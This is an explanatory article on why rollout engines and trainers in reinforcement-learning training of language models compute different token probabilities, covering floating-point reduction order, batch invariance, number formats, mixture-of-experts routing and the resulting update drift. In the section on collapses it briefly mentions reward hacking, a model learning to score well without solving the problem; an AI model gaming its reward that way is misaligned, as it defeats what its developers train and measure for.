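# Non-determinism and reward stability in reinforcement-learning training of language models

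## Why does this kind of training use two programs, and why must they agree?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. Roughly, a large language model writes answers to a set of problems, a checker scores each answer, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers apply this method to models that have already learned from existing text, and it has driven much of the recent progress in machine reasoning.

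Most systems divide this work between two programs. A rollout engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the answers. A trainer, such as FSDP (part of the PyTorch library) or Megatron (from NVIDIA), calculates how to change the weights. Both programs load the same model, and the training method assumes that both compute the same probabilities from it. In practice the probabilities differ, usually by very little and occasionally by a lot, and some training runs fail as a result.

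Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) brought the problem to wide notice on August 5 in a post titled *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. They found that, with the same weights, vLLM gave some tokens (words or pieces of words) a probability of 1 while FSDP gave them a probability of 0. They proposed reweighting the training loss as a remedy, and within weeks the developers of five open-source training frameworks (slime, verl, OAT, SkyRL and OpenRLHF) had adopted it. The post later became a NeurIPS workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*.

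In September, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why an engine can give different answers to the same request, and how to prevent this. That same month, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), working at ByteDance, attributed a series of failed training runs to the mismatch between the two programs. In November, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* described a small training run in which the programs matched bit for bit.

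### From a mathematics problem to a reward

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. Given the text so far, called the prefix, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The engine samples a token by drawing one at random according to those probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Programs mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The unit for natural logarithms is the nat. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0 nats, and a token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69 nats. If two log-probabilities differ by 0.01 nats, the probabilities differ by about 1%.

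Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The model writes some reasoning and ends with a number. A checking program returns 1 if that number is 5050 and 0 if it is not. The model's full response, including the reasoning, is called a rollout, and the score is its reward. Because the checker grades only the final number, a rollout of several thousand tokens gets a single score, which the training rule has to spread over all the tokens.

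### The update, and the assumption inside it

A simple rule for doing so is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for a rollout and $R(y)$ for its reward. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the probability distribution over answers that the weights define. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, also called the score, is the direction of weight change that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}$ means an average over rollouts drawn from $\pi_\theta$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each update samples some answers and moves the weights to make each answer more likely, in proportion to its reward.

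The formula comes from differentiating the average reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y)$, with respect to the weights, which gives $\sum_y R(y)\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)$. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, this equals $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$. There are too many possible answers to sum over, but if answers are sampled with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$, the average of $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over a few hundred of them estimates the sum. So $\pi_\theta$ appears twice, once as the source of the samples and once inside the gradient, and it has to be the same distribution both times. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) state the condition in these terms in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*.

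With two programs the condition fails. The engine draws rollouts from its own distribution $q$, while the trainer differentiates its own distribution $p$, and the update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y)\big].$$

This is no longer the gradient of the average reward under either program. In a simple example, there are only two possible answers, both earn a reward of 1, and the trainer assigns each a probability of 0.5. The model has nothing to learn, and if each answer makes up half the samples, their effects on the update cancel. But if the engine samples the first answer 60% of the time, that answer has the larger effect, and the update raises its probability even though both answers earn the same reward.

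Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from exactly the distribution being updated, and off-policy otherwise. Some papers use the term less strictly. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, calls training on-policy when both programs hold the same weights, regardless of numerical differences between them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative to the derivation above, deriving a close relative of REINFORCE without assuming any particular source for the training data. This result may help explain why off-policy training works as often as it does, but it does not guarantee that any given gap between the programs is harmless.

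### Advantages, ratios and clipping

Current algorithms add two refinements to REINFORCE. One replaces the reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem. If the model adds the numbers from 1 to 100 eight times and gets 5050 twice, the average reward is 0.25. The two correct answers then have an advantage of +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25, so the update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Subtracting the average makes the estimate less noisy. On-policy, as Marek and Ryabinin note, it scales the expected update, by 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its direction.

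The other refinement lets the trainer take several steps from one batch of rollouts, because rollouts take a lot of compute to generate. Liu and colleagues collected 1,024 rollouts at a time, 16 for each of 64 problems. In some runs the trainer made a single update from all 1,024, and in others it split them into mini-batches of 256 and made four updates. Before the fourth update, the weights had already changed three times since the engine generated the rollouts.

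To keep such reuse under control, the algorithms PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) track a policy ratio for each token $y_t$ after its prefix $h_t$:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid h_t)}$$

The numerator uses the current weights and the denominator the weights that wrote the rollout. The loss for a token with advantage $A$ is

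$$-\min\big(r_t A,\;\text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clipping means replacing any value outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token in a correct answer whose old probability was 0.50. As training raises that probability, the token keeps contributing to the update until it reaches 0.60, where the ratio is 1.2. Past that point the loss is flat and the token stops pushing. For a token in a wrong answer, the push downward stops at 0.40. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient alive when a token has moved the wrong way, so clipping never prevents a correction.

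Clipping limits how far the weights move from their starting point, where every ratio should be exactly 1. When the two programs compute different probabilities, ratios that use the engine's reported probability as the denominator differ from 1 before the first update. If the trainer recomputes the denominator, the ratios start at 1, but they no longer account for the answers having come from a different distribution.

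### Why the trainer does not write its own rollouts

Using one program for both jobs would remove all of this trouble, but it would be too slow. A trainer that receives a finished answer of 10,000 tokens has every token from the start, so it can compute all 10,000 log-probabilities in parallel in one pass through the model. Generating the same answer normally takes 10,000 passes in a row, because each token depends on the ones before it.

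These passes are also inefficient. According to *SortedRL* (2026), memory bandwidth usually limits their speed, because the GPU repeatedly loads the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results for the text so far (the KV cache), but does comparatively little arithmetic with them. For a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, one round of rollouts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

The share of total time spent writing depends on the length of the answers and on the system. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model at a maximum length of 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% at 32,000 or above. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, a 2026 lecture by Yao, Liu and colleagues on their earlier finding, puts it at about 70% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Jiang's *IsoExec* (2026) reports an average step of 1,225 seconds on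 a single machine with eight GPUs, with 591 seconds of writing (about 48%) and 499 of training. Even at that lower share, a slow engine would delay everything else.

Specialized engines exist because training and generating text make different demands on the hardware. A trainer needs memory for gradients, intermediate activations and the optimizer's running statistics. An engine doesn't need to store these, so it can use the space for its KV cache, which lets it serve many requests together. As a result, the best way to split the model across several GPUs also differs, as do the fastest kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out single operations such as matrix multiplication.

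*INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on the model of the same name, describes a system in which an FSDP trainer and a group of vLLM servers run on separate machines. A coordinating process sends rollouts to the trainer and new weights to the servers. On a single eight-GPU machine, the two programs more often share the GPUs and take turns. In both arrangements, the inference engine uses a copy of the trainer's weights that is only as recent as the last transfer.

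### The mismatch and its two parts

For one token, the training-inference mismatch is the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$\delta_t = \log p(y_t\mid h_t) - \log q(y_t\mid h_t),$$

with $p$ the trainer's distribution and $q$ the engine's. It is zero when the programs agree, positive when the trainer considers the token more likely, and negative when it considers it less likely.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on one sentence. The model Qwen3-8B was answering a competition problem, with the engine always taking the most probable token, and wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs nearly agreed at most positions, but after "states" the trainer's most probable token was a colon followed by a blank line, with a log-probability of −0.577 nats, or a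 probability of 0.56. The trainer therefore gave "that", the engine's top choice, a probability of at most 0.44. Whole batches in the study showed the same pattern. The average size of $\delta_t$ was small, but the worst tokens came close to 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

The mismatch has two sources. Even with identical weights, the programs round their sums differently, and this leaves a numerical discrepancy. In addition the engine may hold older weights than the trainer, and this is staleness. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two exactly by means of a third number, the trainer's log-probability at the engine's old weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$:

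$$\log p_\theta - \log q \;=\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta - \log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}} - \log q}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

Suppose the engine gives a token a probability of 0.50. The trainer gives it 0.52 with the same old weights and 0.60 after a few updates. In log probability, the numerical discrepancy is 0.039 nats, the staleness is 0.143, and the whole mismatch is their sum, 0.182. Zheng and colleagues write the same split as a product, in which the mismatch ratio (0.52/0.50 = 1.04) times the policy ratio (0.60/0.52 ≈ 1.15) equals 0.60/0.50 = 1.2.

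Staleness is largely a choice, which operators accept in exchange for speed. It arises whenever the trainer makes several updates from one batch, and whenever the engine keeps generating text while the trainer works. In the second case, a long answer can begin under one version of the weights and end under another. Marek and Ryabinin point out that agents working on software may finish some tasks in minutes and need hours or days for others, so waiting for the slowest would leave expensive hardware idle.

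The numerical discrepancy is less well understood. Li and colleagues found it approximately constant over training, but their runs lasted only 40 steps. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the discrepancy is a fixed numerical artifact, reporting that its size depended on the point the model had reached in training and that smaller updates suppressed it. If that holds generally, an unstable run may enlarge its own discrepancy, so a large discrepancy at the moment of failure would not show whether the discrepancy or the instability came first.

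Splitting the work between two programs also assumes that both use the same tokens and the same sampling rule, and Li and colleagues list several ways this assumption can fail. Many engines can restrict sampling to the most probable tokens, and some then report the probabilities from before the restriction. Converting an answer to text and back can produce a different sequence of tokens. Discarding some answers according to their reward changes which answers the trainer receives. Careful configuration removes all of these problems, but not the numerical discrepancy.

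### An engine that repeats itself may still disagree with the trainer

The word "deterministic" is confusing here because people use it for several properties. An engine repeats itself if the same request, with the same random seed, always produces the same probabilities and text, whatever other requests it is handling. An engine agrees with the trainer if both compute the same log-probabilities for the same tokens from the same weights. A training run is repeatable if a second run with the same configuration reproduces it bit for bit, including the final weights.

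Two programs can each be deterministic and still disagree with each other. Suppose the engine gives the token "5050" a probability of 0.50 on every run, under any load, and the trainer always gives it 0.52. Their log-probabilities then differ by 0.039 nats every time. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. Special kernels can make an engine's results independent of how many requests it handles at once. But the engine usually splits each weight matrix over several GPUs and the trainer usually does not, and this difference alone is enough to change the probabilities.

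Thinking Machines Lab points out that if the engine gives two different results for the same request, they cannot both match the trainer's single result. Making the engine self-consistent is therefore a first step toward making the two programs agree.

Repeating a whole run exactly also requires the trainer's gradient computation to be deterministic. The slime framework combines SGLang's deterministic mode with Megatron's, as described in its documentation page *Reproducibility*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* announced the combination in September 2025. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* says that full determinism usually reduces throughput by 10 to 30% and advises using it only for debugging, regression testing and research.

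A repeatable run can still have a mismatch between the engine and the trainer, in which case it will fail at the same step every time. Two runs can also diverge from each other even when the engine and trainer agree on every log-probability, because some common kernels for computing gradients add numbers in whatever order the GPU's cores finish. REINFORCE needs the engine and trainer to agree, while repeatability mainly helps engineers find out what went wrong.

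### What a collapse looks like

Researchers usually follow a run by plotting the average reward at each training step. In a stable run, the curve climbs with some noise and eventually levels off. Zheng and colleagues also require benchmark scores to improve along with the training reward, and internal measures, such as the randomness of the model's choices and the distance between the two programs' distributions, to change smoothly.

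A collapse is a large fall in reward from which the run does not recover. Liu and colleagues saw four collapses while training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with software tools. The runs improved steadily at first, then the gradients exploded and the reward fell. Other collapses are slower. In one run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, dropped again after step 1,610 and was near zero from about step 1,665. The first decline began before any spike in the gradients was visible, so monitoring gradients is not a dependable way to catch a collapse early.

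Many other faults produce similar curves. The learning rate may be too high, or another setting may be badly chosen. The reward may be faulty, for instance if the checker marks correct answers wrong because of their formatting. The model may also learn to score well without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking, though in that case the training reward can stay high while real performance falls. Other failures are software errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a memory-saving setting in vLLM that discards the engine's weights between rounds of writing. After the first reload, the engine produced gibberish.

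Not every mismatch leads to a collapse. In their 2026 lecture, Yao and colleagues reported unexpected instability on hard tasks but thought the effect might be negligible on simple ones. Jiang nearly eliminated the mismatch in a 50-step run and saw no meaningful gain in reward, though the run may have been too short for the damage to build up. Researchers therefore tend to suspect the mismatch only after the ordinary explanations have failed. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that the standard fixes did not help and that even runs with only one update per batch broke down, which suggested that the problem lay in the underlying software rather than the learning algorithm.

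## Why do the same weights give different probabilities?

A language model computes each probability with billions of additions and multiplications, and the hardware rounds nearly every result. Two programs that use the same formula and weights may still add the numbers in different orders, so they round at different points and get slightly different totals. The numerical discrepancy between a rollout engine and a trainer starts with these rounding differences. Different number formats can widen it, and a few discrepancies that look like rounding errors come from configuration mistakes.

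### Rounding makes the order of a sum matter

Most engines and trainers store weights and intermediate results in BF16 (bfloat16), a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Seven fraction bits allow only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the values lie further apart as they get larger. Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, give the spacing near a number $x$ as

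$$2^{\lfloor \log_2 |x| \rfloor - 7}.$$

Between 1 and 2 the spacing is about 0.008. Between 256 and 512 it is 2, so BF16 has no way to write 257. The exact sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule settles such ties in favor of the neighbor whose last bit is 0, in this case 256. So

$$(256+1)+1 = 256, \qquad\text{but}\qquad 256+(1+1) = 258.$$

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the result depends on how the terms are grouped. The order in which a program adds up a long sum is called its reduction order, and longer sums have many more possible results. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives), shuffled them 10,000 times and added them up after each shuffle. This produced 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero, even in Python's 64-bit arithmetic,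 which is far more precise than BF16.

In practice, according to Zhang and colleagues, kernels for matrix multiplication and attention commonly keep the running total in FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 fraction bits, rather than in BF16. Near 256 the FP32 spacing is about 0.00003, so the sum above comes out as 258 in either order. This greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because FP32 also rounds and the kernel usually stores its final total in BF16. Suppose two reduction orders give 256.9999 and 257.0001. The first is stored as 256 and the second as 258. Most totals are further from the midpoint between two BF16 values, so both orders give the same stored value. But a model has dozens of layers with thousands of values in each, so some values will round differently, and each of those then enters many sums in the next layer.

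### What a rounding error does to a log-probability

The last layer of the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If rounding shifts the logit of each token $v$ by a small amount $\delta z_v$, Dirhoussi and colleagues show that the log-probability of token $a$ changes by approximately

$$\delta \log \pi(a) \;\approx\; \delta z_a - \sum_v \pi(v)\,\delta z_v .$$

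This is the token's error minus the probability-weighted average error over the vocabulary. An error that shifts all logits equally cancels out. The right-hand side also equals $1-\pi(a)$ times the difference between the token's error and the average error of the other tokens. If that difference is 0.1, the log-probability of a token with probability 0.99 shifts by only 0.001 nats, but that of a token with probability 0.5 shifts by 0.05. Rounding therefore matters most where no token has a probability close to 1. This may partly explain why the size of the mismatch depends on the stage of training, as *Beyond Precision* reports.

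The sentence by Qwen3-8B in the previous section follows this pattern. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first version of that study, gives the log-probabilities for all eight tokens:

| Token | Engine | Trainer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.279 | −0.278 | 0.001 |
| problem | −0.063 | −0.063 | 0.000 |
| states | −0.314 | −0.314 | 0.000 |
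| that | −0.694 | −0.827 | −0.133 |
| there | −0.000 | −0.000 | 0.000 |
| exist | −0.030 | −0.038 | −0.008 |
| real | −0.000 | −0.000 | 0.000 |
| numbers | −0.000 | −0.000 | 0.000 |

The programs' probabilities agreed to three decimal places where the model was nearly certain. They differed most at "that", where the model was least certain and the programs' top choices differed. The programs gave "States" the same probability, even though it was only 0.73, so they can disagree when the model is uncertain but don't always.

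Averages hide such tokens. The gaps of nearly 1 nat mentioned earlier came from batches whose mean gap was small. Dirhoussi and colleagues compared FP32 and BF16 arithmetic in another small model and found gaps orders of magnitude larger on rare tokens.

### The dispute over concurrency

People often attribute changes in an engine's reduction order to the GPU's parallelism, but in September 2025 Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab argued that this explanation misses the main cause. A GPU spreads its work over many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic add"), the reduction order varies from run to run. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) offered a version of this explanation, and He and his colleagues quoted a sentence from it as an example of the common view.

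The post's first piece of evidence is a test in which a GPU multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times and produced bitwise identical results every time. The cores finish in an unpredictable order, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic, because either one core computes a whole sum or several cores compute parts of it and the kernel combines the parts in a fixed order. According to the post, the forward pass of a typical language model (the computation that produces its probabilities) contains no atomic adds. An engine that receives exactly the same set of requests therefore returns the same results.

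The probabilities vary because the set of requests varies. An engine processes many requests together in a batch to save time, and the size of the batch affects how the kernels divide up their sums. The lab demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The result for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The lab chose inputs that exaggerate the effect, with products as large as a million that mostly cancel. Running the script again on the same machine gives the same difference. Users of a shared server cannot see how busy it is, so the server's answers appear to vary at random. The lab expects the same from servers that run on CPUs or on Google's TPU chips.

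The lab tested a full model by giving Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The engine always took the most probable token, so in principle all the completions should have been the same. There were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared 78 times. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, whose results for one request do not depend on the others in the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

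This last result is less decisive than it looks, because the replacement kernels would also have removed any dependence on timing. Together with the repeated multiplication, though, it strongly suggests that batch size was the cause in this engine. Zhang and colleagues, however, write that thread scheduling can affect the order in which a matrix multiplication combines its split sums, and that operations which combine results across GPUs are often nondeterministic. Whether timing matters thus depends on the kernel. The experiments of Yuan and colleagues don't settle the question, because they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware.

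A difference in reduction order between the two programs produces the same gap in probabilities each time they process the same tokens under the same conditions, whereas random timing would produce a new error on every pass. Engineers can remove the gap by making both programs use the same fixed order.

### Where the engine and the trainer add differently

A difference in batch size alone would be enough to make the engine and the trainer compute different probabilities. During a round of rollouts, the engine's batch shrinks as short answers finish and grows as new requests arrive. The trainer packs finished answers into its own batches. LMSYS explains that changing the batch size changes both the size of the blocks a kernel splits a sum into and the order in which it adds them.

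A matrix multiplication kernel typically cuts the output matrix into square tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes every sum in it from start to finish. A 1,024 by 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, so it occupies only 64 cores, too few to use a large GPU fully. A "split-K" kernel therefore divides each sum between two or more cores and adds their partial totals at the end. This is faster for small batches but changes the reduction order. The GPU's special matrix units also have different instructions for different tile sizes, and each instruction may add numbers in a different order. With a batch of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use these units.

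Attention, the operation that lets each token draw on the tokens before it, has the same problem, and there it is harder to fix. When an engine generates one token of a long answer, it has to compare that token with everything in the KV cache. A single token gives the cores little work to divide, so engines usually split the cache among them. With 1,000 entries and four cores, each core takes 250. If the load on the engine changes the number of pieces, the engine splits the sums in different places.

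Unlike the inference engine, a trainer has no cache, because it processes the whole answer at once. The slides *LLM RL Training-Rollout Mismatch* (Wang, 2026) list this difference first among the causes of the mismatch. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. It needs three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones, or five in total, while a trainer covers the same 128 tokens in four. The block boundaries therefore differ, and so do the partial totals, even if the engine is serving only one request.

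The two programs also use different kernel libraries. Engines tend to use libraries written for inference, such as FlashInfer, that trainers cannot use. Two libraries may use different block sizes or merge different operations into one kernel. Merging operations avoids storing the intermediate result in BF16. Wang notes that vLLM's output layer also runs at a different precision from that of Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common basis for trainers. The importance of these differences varies. Dirhoussi and colleagues treated the remaining difference between libraries as negligible once both programs computed in BF16, but their model had only 0.6 billion parameters and their task was to produce the shortest possible answer.

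Changing the type of GPU also changes the results. Each generation has its own low-level instructions for multiplying matrices, so even batch-invariant kernels can give different results on different architectures (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026). *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a page of notes, ranks three NVIDIA GPUs by the mismatch seen in training, measured as KL divergence. This is the average of $\log q - \log p$ over tokens that the engine samples, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. The notes give 0.0005 to 0.001 for the H20, 0.001 to 0.01 for the L20 and 0.01 to 1 for the A100. These ranges probably come from Liu and colleagues, who have since corrected several of the figure readings in their post, so only the rough ordering deserves much weight.

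The number of GPUs can affect the probabilities because an engine that splits a weight matrix across several GPUs also splits some of its sums. Each GPU adds up its own part, and the engine then combines the partial sums, so the number of GPUs changes how the additions are grouped. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B wrote different answers to the same competition problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs, and that this change alone caused accuracy to vary by more than 4%.

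### Different number formats

The causes so far apply when both programs use BF16. Many engines save time and memory by using FP8, an 8-bit format, while the trainer stays in BF16. Li and colleagues compared the two formats on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The numerical discrepancy was below 0.001 nats per token in BF16 and about 0.02 with FP8 weights, activations and KV cache. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that for mixture-of-experts models, the gap between an FP8 engine and a BF16 trainer grows with model size.

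A gap also opens when the trainer is more precise than the engine. Dirhoussi and colleagues ran the engine in BF16 and the trainer in FP32, and measured a gap of about 0.076 nats. The extra precision brought the trainer closer to the exact mathematical result but moved it away from the engine.

The weights themselves may also differ slightly. Trainers often keep them in FP32 and send the engine a BF16 copy. A weight of 1.0 has to grow by about 0.004 before the copy changes, which takes around 3,900 updates with steps of one millionth. Dirhoussi and colleagues estimate that in a run of 100 such steps, only weights smaller than about 0.026 can change in the engine. If the trainer rounds its weights to BF16 before each multiplication, as many do, the trainer and engine use the same values and this difference disappears.

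### Why mixture-of-experts models are hit harder

In an ordinary ("dense") model, a slightly different input to a layer leads to a slightly different output, but in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model it can change the output much more. In each MoE layer, a small router computes a score for every expert and keeps only the $K$ experts with the highest scores. If the expert in place $K$ has a score of 1.3001 and the next one 1.3000, an error of 0.0002 can swap them. The token then passes through a different part of the network, and the error in the layer's output depends on how much the two experts differ, however small the rounding error was.

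Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted these flips in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang to answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same text through Megatron and compared the routers' choices. About 10% of routers selected a different set of experts. Because every token passes through many routers, 94% of tokens had at least one flip, with an average of about six per token.

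Most of these flips must have little effect, since the two programs still largely agree. One reason is that a near-tie at the cutoff affects the last expert to be included, which has the smallest weight in the layer's output. That weight is at most one eighth in this model, which has eight active experts. Still, the effect on the probabilities is clear. Ma and colleagues estimated the KL divergence by averaging $r - 1 - \log r$ over about 20 million tokens, where $r$ is the mismatch ratio. They obtained 0.0015 for the MoE and 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. (A gap of 0.036 nats on every token would produce the dense model's figure.) Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE.

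The two models differ in more than their routers, so this comparison cannot show that routing is responsible. Ma and colleagues got stronger evidence from router replay, in which Megatron reuses the experts that SGLang chose. This reduced the divergence to 0.00075, about the size of the ordinary discrepancy, and removed nearly nine tenths of the MoE's excess over the dense model.

### Differences that have nothing to do with rounding

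The configuration problems described earlier would persist even with perfect arithmetic, and some of them produce large gaps. In top-p sampling, for example, the engine keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to cover a share $p$ of the total probability, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If the kept tokens' original probabilities add up to 0.9, a token with a model probability of 0.45 is sampled with probability 0.50. If the engine reports 0.45, comparing that number with the trainer's will show no difference, although the true gap is 0.105 nats, more than a hundred times the BF16 discrepancy that Li and colleagues measured.

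The same confusion arises with other adjustments before sampling, such as the temperature setting, which makes the distribution flatter or sharper. The trainer needs the adjusted probabilities from which the engine drew the token. According to Wang, vLLM's V1 engine at first could not directly return these values, but its developers have since fixed this.

Tokenization can also make the probabilities differ. Suppose the engine writes 5050 as the two tokens "50" and "50". If a framework passes the answer on as plain text, the trainer's tokenizer may split it into "505" and "0". The trainer will then compute probabilities for tokens that the engine never sampled. Passing on the original token IDs avoids this. Finally, bugs can cause differences, as with the vLLM memory setting described earlier that left the engine without usable weights.

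Li and colleagues ruled out the first three problems in their experiments by sampling at temperature 1 without any cutoff and passing token numbers directly. Without similar precautions, a measured gap is weak evidence of a difference in arithmetic.

### How small gaps become different answers

The most widely quoted figure in this field is a variation of up to 9% in accuracy. It comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025 under the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They tested four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The engine always chose the most probable token, so nothing was left to chance by design. For the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, was:

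| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

FP16 is a 16-bit format with ten fraction bits, three more than BF16. The first two models write long chains of reasoning before answering, which gives a small error more opportunities to change the text. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. The two configurations therefore produced different words, and each continued from its own text. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first model's answers diverged on more than 90% of problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32.

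The 9% variation reflects how easily numerical errors change the generated text more than how large those errors are. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. The same model's score varied by about one point on MATH500. Averaging 64 sampled answers to each AIME problem reduced the variation in BF16 to 0.37 points.

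Token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on A100 GPUs than on L40S GPUs. Small batches produced more variation than large ones, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that small batches involve more sequential steps in which rounding errors can accumulate, but they did not test this.

In reinforcement learning, the trainer only scores the engine's tokens, each after the engine's own prefix, so a change in which token is most likely cannot lead the trainer into a different text. The gaps in log-probability still add up over an answer. If each of 10,000 tokens is off by 0.001 nats, the total will typically be around 0.1 nats when the errors have random signs, and 10 nats when they all have the same sign. With their FP8 engine, Li and colleagues measured a total of 8.9 nats on long answers, which means that the engine's and trainer's probabilities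 for the whole answer differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

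## How can a tiny difference in probabilities ruin the reward?

A small error in one update does little harm if later updates correct it. It becomes dangerous when every update repeats it or when one error enlarges the next. Marek and Ryabinin showed that the mismatch adds a term to the update that can repeat or grow in this way. Other researchers blame a few very improbable tokens, or point out that training improves the trainer's version of the model while users receive the engine's version. These explanations are partly compatible, and none of them accounts for every failed run.

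### A pull that has nothing to do with learning

Consider one position in a rollout, after some prefix. The engine draws the next token $v$ with probability $q_v$, and the trainer gives it probability $p_v$. Write $s_v = \nabla_\theta \log p_v$ for the token's score, the direction that makes it more likely. Averaged over the engine's choices, this position contributes $\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]$ to the update. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

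$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] \;=\; \bar R\,\bar s \;+\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[(R-\bar R)(s-\bar s)\big],$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean reward after this prefix and $\bar s = \sum_v q_v s_v$ is the mean score. Marek and Ryabinin call the product $\bar R\,\bar s$ drift.

The model should learn from the covariance, because it depends on which tokens tend to come before high rewards. Drift depends on the rewards only through their mean, so it contains no information about which token helped.

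If the programs agree, drift vanishes. Since $p_v s_v = \nabla_\theta p_v$, the sum $\sum_v p_v s_v$ is the gradient of $\sum_v p_v$, which is always 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Subtracting this zero from the mean score gives

$$\bar s = \sum_v (q_v - p_v)\, s_v .$$

The mean score's component for the logit of token $v$ is exactly $q_v - p_v$, which is zero for every token only when the two distributions match.

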